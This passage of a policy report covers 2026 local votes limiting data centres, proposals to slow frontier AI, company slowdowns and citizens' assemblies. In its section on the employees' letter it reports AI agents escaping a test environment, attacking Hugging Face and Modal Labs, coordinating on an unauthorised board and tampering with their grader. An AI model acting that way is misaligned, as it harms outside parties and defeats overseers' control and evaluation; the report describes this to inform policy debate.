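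Many places cap the size of data centres instead, typically at 25 megawatts. National Law Review (2026) explains that such a cap allows what most people consider a normal data centre and excludes the giant ones, though critics doubt that the figure has a clear technical basis. An organiser in Mandan, North Dakota, whose group wants a 25-megawatt cap, told Prairie Public that the group had looked for limits that had survived elsewhere without a big legal challenge (*Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use*, 2026).

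Voters can also reserve future decisions for themselves. In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require the city to get their approval before it creates any special tax district worth more than $10 million. In *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, Katzenberger (2026) called this the first vote of its kind. Cities use these districts to pay for a project's roads and pipes with the property tax the project will later bring in. The rule applied only to future projects, so it did not stop the data centre campus already planned for the city.

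Residents can put a question on the ballot by collecting signatures, either to propose a rule (an initiative) or to challenge one that the council has passed (a referendum). Councils can also refer questions to voters. More than half of the measures in November 2026 began as citizens' initiatives, according to the news site Capital B.

Petitions often fail on procedure. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists several that had run into problems by April. A clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026) reports that residents of Trenton, Ohio, got their vote only after the state's Supreme Court ordered the city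 to hold it.

### Upper Sandusky, Ohio

Upper Sandusky is a town of 6,600 people in the farmland of northwest Ohio. In June 2026 Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas power station and data centres on about 146 acres at the edge of town, at a cost of about $900 million. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that Smartland would not build or run the data centres itself. The company planned to sell electricity to a customer next door, so residents did not know which AI company, if any, would use the site.

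Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people* describes the opposition, mostly through an interview with Angela Huffman, whose family has farmed nearby for six generations. She is president of Farm Action, which campaigns against corporate power in agriculture. Huffman contacted a resident who had shared a local newspaper's article about the plan on Facebook, and they started a group that grew to about 700 members. Residents went to public meetings and requested government records. Smartland withdrew its zoning request but kept promoting the project, including at an event in a church.

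Residents asked the council for a twelve-month moratorium, and on 6 July it unanimously approved six months. The residents used the time to draft a city charter amendment with lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a statewide campaign. It would ban from the city any data centre with a peak demand above 25 megawatts.

The organisers believed they needed 155 valid signatures to put the measure on the ballot, and on 3 August they handed in 301. Election officials accepted only 192, but the charter required 212, which left the campaign 20 short with hours to go before the deadline. On 5 August the residents handed in another 50 signatures. Officials accepted 37 of them, bringing the total to 229, which was 17 more than required.

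On 3 November, 1,893 people voted for the amendment and 568 against, or nearly 77 per cent in favour. The vote is much better evidence of local opinion than the petition was, because about 2,460 people took part and the midterm election gave them other reasons to turn out. Smartland said it respected the democratic process and would take time to evaluate the outcome.

Residents made some weak arguments along with good ones. *NO Data Center in Upper Sandusky*, an online petition, objected that the data centre would use 100,000 gallons of water a month. A ban that voters in Kansas passed on the same day applies only to data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day. The petition also complained that local leaders had never seriously discussed the plan with the public, an argument that did not depend on any estimate of water use.

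The amendment also applies only within the city limits. Much of the surrounding county consists of townships, some without comparable zoning rules, and Huffman says residents are now working with people there.

### The votes of November and December 2026

National Law Review counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November and found that voters favoured limits in 40 of them. In some cases they did so by rejecting a proposal. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, about 80 per cent of voters rejected each of four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres on particular plots.

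The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where Applied Digital was already building a data centre for Oracle. About three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow such industrial projects. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026), a councillor warned that, had the measure passed, the company might have tried to remove its land from the city, which could have cost Harwood the tax revenue. The measure's sponsor disliked the wording that the town put on the ballot and said "even I would've voted no".

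Other trackers found different totals. Redbud Consulting counted at least 45 measures, and the Ohio Capital Journal counted 47. Chen (2026) reported in *Election results 2026* that Ballotpedia had found at least 50, and that 46 of the 47 already decided favoured limits. Ballotpedia counted all of 2026, so its total included earlier votes such as Port Washington's. Trackers may also differ on whether Wilmington's four questions are one measure or four, and on whether to include a measure about industrial projects in general. None of them found more than one win for the industry.

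Only some of the results were bans, though some reports treated nearly all of them that way. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted at least six places that voted to ban construction and halt all planned data centres. Other places adopted size caps, public hearings or pauses as short as 180 days. The Kansas ban lasts ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it.

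On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that Serverfarm was already building beside the local hospital. Opponents had collected enough signatures to force the vote, but about 65 per cent of the roughly 1,000 people who voted supported the bonds. Serverfarm, not the city, must repay them, and they come with a 65 per cent cut in property tax for 30 years. In Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026), Debra Hobbs, one of the opponents, said that many residents had not known about the project until construction began. She also thought Serverfarm's local spending, including $150,000 for the schools, had helped win people over. Another vote is due in North Dakota on 15 December.

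### Blocked and delayed investment

Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted estimates of how much building local opposition has disrupted.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

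The 2025 figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the latest figure from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) combines blocked and delayed projects in one total, so a data centre delayed by a few months is counted together with one that its builder abandoned. Data Center Watch sells the details of individual projects instead of publishing them, so outsiders cannot easily check the totals.

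Trackers also disagree when they count only cancellations. For July to September 2026, Heatmap Pro found about $130 billion in cancelled investment, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that another firm, Relae, found $64 billion for the same three months. Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments refused permission for seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and the companies withdrew the other five. Costs are disclosed for only about 60 per cent of projects, so trackers have to estimate the rest or leave them out.

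All these totals also measure announced spending, and companies announce far more data centres than they build, so some of the cancelled projects might have failed anyway. In February the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 projects due for completion in 2026 to be delayed. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition among the causes.

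### What voters objected to

In Ohio, some people told WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills, while others mentioned noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about the projects (*Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). National polls show similar worries. In September 2026, 54 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January, and half said they were mostly bad for home energy costs (*Technology Injunctions*, Eurasia Review).

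The opposition extends beyond people's own neighbourhoods. An ABC News poll found 72 per cent of Americans against new data centres in their communities and 66 per cent against building more anywhere in the country. Neither figure measures support for slowing AI research. Huffman says she doesn't oppose AI, and the November measures set limits on power, land and public money, not on AI models. A company would answer most of the objections, and could still train the same model, if it paid for its own power station, used little water and kept the noise down.

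### The case for building, and Washington's response

The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimates past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030, and argues that communities with new restrictions will lose jobs and tax revenue. Trenton's government told residents that two projects would pay for a one-year suspension of the city's general fund property tax and provide millions of dollars for schools. These are substantial benefits for a small city. The argument about jobs is weaker because a state legislator who supports the Clarksville project promised just over 200 permanent jobs from a $6.6 billion investment, or about $33 million per job.

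Combs (2026) reported in *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom* that President Donald Trump condemned New York's moratorium and said Governor Kathy Hochul opposed data centres for political reasons. His administration has also tried to address complaints about bills with a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, meant to keep the cost of data centres off household bills. Trump promoted the pledge in July 2026, and Rowe (2026) wrote in *WATCH LIVE* that he would announce that 23 governors had signed it. A related Senate bill would require state utility commissions to consider, but not to adopt, rules on who pays for the power.

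Trump had already ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to issue data centre permits faster, but the order did not change local zoning. At an event in November 2026, a Commerce Department official said the department had explored guidance for states, which they would be free to ignore. *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an AT&T executive at the same event argued for federal permitting rules that would override conflicting state ones.

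The administration also wants data centres on federal land, partly to get round state and local opposition. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) describes two bills by the Democratic representatives Maxine Dexter and Rashida Tlaib that would forbid this. Other Democrats, whose party won control of Congress in November, want a national moratorium on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, called for one in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. A company blocked by a local vote can try another American town, which a national moratorium would prevent.

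### How far the votes reach AI research

A project that already has permits often keeps them, because state law may protect rights a builder acquired before the rules changed. Trenton's new cap blocks the city's plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data centre, 40 times the limit. But according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026), it is uncertain whether the vote will stop a 250-megawatt data centre that the property company Prologis is already building. In Piqua, another Ohio city, voters banned large data centres and removed three city commissioners, but officials could not tell whether the ban affected the $1 billion data centre already under way for Meta.

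Towns can also face expensive lawsuits. The property company Thor Equities sued Urbana, Ohio, in June after a moratorium and new zoning rules blocked its project. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the company has offered the city $50 million to settle and let it build, and that the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it keeps fighting the lawsuit. Residents still voted in November for a cap of 7.5 megawatts.

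Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026) uses satellite images to find when builders start on foundations and steel. It estimates that the United States has 58 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction, which is nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts in operation and almost six times New York City's peak demand for power. New starts fell by 28 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 8.4 gigawatts, but October was the second-biggest month on record. More than a third of October's total came from three buildings that will be used by Anthropic, Microsoft, and Oracle with OpenAI.

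The measures of November 2026 have not stopped frontier research, and nothing suggests that they have slowed it yet. They have given some towns real control over what companies build there. For the industry as a whole, they mainly raise costs and move projects elsewhere. Companies have to spend more on lawyers, local benefits and their own power supplies, and a company that loses in one town can look for another. Early market commentary cited by National Law Review suggests that buildings with permits and power are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to approve. That would favour the big companies that already have them over smaller competitors.

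State governments could do more. The governors or governors-elect of nine states have imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview estimates that these states hold 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity. If the pauses are long and the other states follow, frontier developers may run short of computing power. They might respond by building abroad, but Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to do that. If he succeeded, developers would lose one way around the local votes that he wants to overcome. He threatened a "tremendous tax" but gave no details, and only Congress can impose taxes.

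Even a serious shortage of computing power would leave the developer to decide what to cut. A company could limit its customers' use of a model while keeping its researchers fully supplied, and no town could tell the difference from outside. The shortage would also not affect developers in China. It would take time to arrive, too, because a data centre opens about two years after the decision to build it. On that timing, a project that voters blocked in November 2026 would not have supplied computing power until late 2028.

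## The debate over slowing frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

The local votes of November 2026 set limits on data centres. A separate debate, about slowing AI research itself, began in 2023, mostly among people outside the leading AI companies. By late 2026 the heads of several of those companies also wanted research to slow, but they disagreed with campaigners about how much and about who should enforce the slowdown.

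### A pause letter and a call for a ban

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter to AI laboratories. The signatories asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

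Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the dangers of AI on that year's models to studying human psychology on bacteria, and asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The pause letter's signatories had proposed that laboratories and outside experts use it to agree on shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Researchers might have learned little from the weak models, but companies could have started arranging audits, which they were still discussing in 2026.

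In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

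The demand had changed from a delay with a minimum length to a ban that could end only if both scientists and the public agreed. But the signatories did not define how much public support would be enough, or in which countries. The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing had not defined this either. The statement was not binding, but within a year two members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence.

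### The employees' letter of July 2026

Two developments in the summer of 2026 brought the debate over a slowdown into the AI companies themselves. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which can then speed up the next round. In June Anthropic announced that its Claude models were writing 80 per cent of its code and could propose research directions. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* quotes one of the company's founders, who wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

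The second was the escape of OpenAI's models during a hacking test. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents got out of their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

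OpenAI disclosed the escape on 21 July. A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories begin by writing that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed, and that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They ask the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

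akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were 1,224. Some were senior executives, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The letter shows that many people with inside knowledge of frontier research wanted a way to slow it down, but it does not show what most employees thought, because the signatories chose themselves.

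According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the letter's signers asked for tools to use if slowing down ever became necessary. Nothing in the request gave the public a part in deciding when to use them. The signers did not specify a speed limit or ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down could all sign, and companies could endorse the letter without changing their plans. In 1974, Paul Berg's committee went further, asking biologists to stop particular experiments at once.

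### Amodei's three steps

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He based this concern on his own judgement, not on a published model or experiment.

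By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He proposed three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
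2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei argued that the second would work best through regulation of all American frontier companies, because regulation would cover those unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily.

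He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. But his plan does not itself include public deliberation, and companies, evaluators and governments would set the pace.

### How much time the lead over China allows

Amodei thinks an American slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He therefore wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that Amodei asked for action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of data centres elsewhere. He also wants stronger protection against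 the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

This condition limits how long a slowdown could last. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American companies stopped while Chinese ones continued at the same speed, the lead would be gone within a year. A slowdown of one or two years therefore depends on China slowing down as well, by agreement or because it lacks chips.

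Seeking China's cooperation on AI safety while restricting its access to computing power is awkward for the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like to Beijing under such restrictions. China might still cooperate on measures that protect it from accidents, since these do not require it to accept second place.

### Washington, Beijing and the other companies

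Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day in a post, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Musk also supported the call. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who endorsed some version of it within hours.

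Others in the industry had more reservations. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed embedded evaluators but warned against concentrating oversight in a few companies. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already had strong reasons to make their systems safe, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same.

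President Trump rejected the proposal, calling efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". It also reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and exclude the country from global governance. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt that governance.

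Both governments therefore treated a proposal for restraint as a threat to their position in the race. Even so, when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei later praised the hotline, which can help after an accident but does not limit either country's research.

Some campaigners thought Amodei had asked for far too little. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

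### The suspicion of self-interest

Anthropic was leading the AI industry and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. In a newsletter introducing the article, Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to write his essay but not enough to delay the share sale.

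Karpf also disputes the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors can influence a bank because the government can punish it severely, but an evaluator invited in by a company has no such backing. A recent study at Anthropic supports his point, since METR's researchers had no power to stop anything and the company could redact their report.

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors. It also reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Accenture would have a strong financial incentive to keep Anthropic happy, even if its staff were scrupulous.

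The claim about competitors is weaker for start-ups than for companies close to the frontier. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to frontier developers, so a small company would face them only when it caught up and became a serious rival. A general slowdown could also preserve the existing ranking, which would benefit the leading company. But a law that lets regulators block Anthropic's next model could cost the company a great deal, and a company interested only in profit could ask for policies that carry less risk for its business.

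Agreements between rivals to restrict output or slow innovation can also be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei asked for a waiver to let competing companies discuss joint limits. The request is reasonable if the aim is to solve the collective-action problem, but companies could also use the waiver to reduce competition for profit, so any government that grants one would need to monitor their agreements.

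### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". He had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft's Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

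The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for overseeing the results.

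The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later, but it includes no penalty for companies that break them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who checks its work and how.

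Four of the six companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, had already accepted outside evaluation by signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The accord was a bigger change for Meta, which had refused to sign the code. The accord requires less than Amodei's first step, because a company can hire an outside auditor without giving anyone permanent access to its staff and training runs. The four commitments also do not limit the pace of research.

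*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Trump said he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain its powers.

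### Amodei's proposals for a law

Two months later Amodei asked for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a law with five elements. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block it if it was unacceptably dangerous. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

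The other two elements deal with speed. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying models beyond set levels of capability until its safety measures had improved to match.

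These are actual powers to control research, unlike anything in the July letter or the accord. However, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for the capability levels. A regulator would have to choose them, and the law's effect would depend heavily on that choice.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had thought about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm, but he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. He also thinks Anthropic's race to lead the field pushes its rivals to race too.

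### What polls on the pace of AI measure

In national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of people said AI was moving too fast. This 22-point range is too large to be due to chance in samples of a thousand or more, so the wording, the choice of respondents or recent events must have affected the answers.

Earlier American polls show how much the wording of a question can affect the result. In April 2023 YouGov told about 20,000 adults that technology leaders had signed the pause letter, then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent did. The same month the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 adults a differently worded question about pausing AI research, and put support at 51 per cent.

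Some polls ask respondents to weigh a trade-off. In 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. This is better evidence about priorities than asking whether AI is developing too fast, because respondents had to choose between rules and speed. But "rules" could mean anything from a privacy notice to a licence for training runs, and data security is popular in its own right.

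The Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 dealt more directly with a ban. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines support for two different policies, and the institute, which paid for the poll, is a campaign group. Respondents also did not have to consider what would happen if another country went ahead.

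People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of chatbots in schools or of their own jobs, and may want slower adoption rather than slower research. Even those worried about frontier models can want different laws. Amodei and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, both think progress is too fast, but Amodei opposes a ban and Casar has proposed one. If 70 per cent of voters said AI was moving too fast, and they divided equally between a ban, a licensing system and compulsory audits, each law would be the first choice of only about 23 per cent of voters.

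The polls give politicians a reason to act, and if the samples are good, they are less affected by self-selection than open letters. But they don't show how many people would support a particular bill after hearing the case against it.

### The bills before Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill includes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act.

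Many models already on sale took more computation to train than the threshold in Bernie Sanders' bill to pause AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, therefore argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would affect far more than future superintelligence. In Europe the same threshold triggers extra duties, so setting it too low mainly creates paperwork, whereas in a bill that pauses development it could stop harmless work.

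Regulators can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, which is an advantage of limiting computation. But the limit becomes a less accurate measure of danger as developers learn to get more from each operation, so a later model below the limit may be more dangerous than an earlier one above it. Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do, which is more directly related to the danger but harder to measure, especially before training.

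Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
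| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Amodei's plan, and would make his embedded evaluators answerable to the government, as Karpf's criticism suggests they should be. It has one Republican backer, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, could also come late if a company was already using the unreleased model to build the next one.

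Democrats won control of Congress in November, which should help these bills get hearings and votes. But any bill the old Congress has not passed expires when it ends in early January 2027, and a sponsor must then reintroduce it. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A ban on superintelligence is therefore very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or another serious incident leads his party to support a ban.

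A narrower law has better prospects. In November Casar described a ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, and Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement. They disagree on most other points. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that after the second essay Casar repeated that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". But a politician who wants a ban and a developer who wants a waiting period might both support a rule that keeps people involved in designing each new model.

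Any of these laws would be stronger than the accord because a regulator could enforce it against companies that refused to cooperate, but none could stop a developer that trained its models in China and published the weights.

### Which developers slowed down

OpenAI slowed down after its models escaped, though accounts differ on what it stopped. According to Axios, Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. The Indian Express reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Holland & Knight write that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the interruption was temporary.

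Altman said OpenAI paused because of the security breach, and public pressure probably had little to do with the decision. In September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the escape, according to Basu. Employees had therefore been unable to persuade the company to pause before the accident made it do so.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer slowing down voluntarily. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that it could last longer. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow.

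A six-week delay is a little more than a third of METR's estimate of how long AI's time horizons take to double. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can end them whenever it likes.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. One would expect this difference from a company that will accept a longer delay only if its rivals must too.

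Most of the evidence for these changes comes from the companies themselves. Embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and could in principle confirm when training starts. That would make Anthropic's promises easier to trust than OpenAI's account of its summer pause. The evidence for Meta's delay of its Muse agent is Zuckerberg's statement.

Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In China, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. Neither company has given any sign that it slowed its research, though the release dates are not proof that it didn't, because a company can prepare a release long in advance.

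## Citizens' assemblies on AI and the proposal that one should set the pace

Dario Amodei's plan leaves the pace of frontier AI to companies, evaluators and governments. Eleven days after his September essay, the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, published *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes that a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world set the pace instead.

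An assembly would include far fewer people than the polls on the pace of AI did, but its members would have time to hear arguments against their initial views.

### How an assembly works

Organisers usually draw lots twice. They first send invitations to thousands of random addresses or phone numbers. They then draw a smaller group from the people who accept, so that it matches the population in age, sex, region and often education. The second draw corrects for groups that answer less often, but not for traits that nobody measured, such as an interest in AI.

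The members then hear evidence. On a disputed subject, organisers often ask people with opposing views to approve the briefing papers and speakers, and members can usually request other witnesses. Whoever runs this stage has a lot of influence. An assembly on the pace of AI that heard mainly from people worried about extinction would probably reach a different conclusion from one that heard mainly from cancer researchers.

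Most of the discussion takes place at small tables, where a facilitator stops confident speakers from taking over. The members draft recommendations and vote on them, and the body that commissioned the assembly decides what to do next.

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* counts more than 600 citizens' assemblies, on subjects from abortion to urban planning. Governments rarely commit to carrying out an assembly's recommendations, but in a 2021 survey of four European countries cited in the guide, between 55 and 71 per cent of people thought they should have to.

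Most assemblies have between 50 and 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). The paper cites studies in which participants learned facts about the policy and changed their views in response to evidence. But a well-run discussion can still have no effect on policy. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a recurrent complaint that citizens deliberate and make recommendations, and then nobody can tell what the institution did with them. Two exercises from 2024 differed greatly on this point.

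### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

In 2024 scammers in Taiwan were buying online advertisements that used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Tang's ministry wanted to stop them, but people also told the government not to censor speech. So the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and asked what they should do together. The message came from 111, which people know is a government number. Tang recounts that thousands volunteered for an online assembly and that the ministry chose 447 of them to match the makeup of Taiwan's population.

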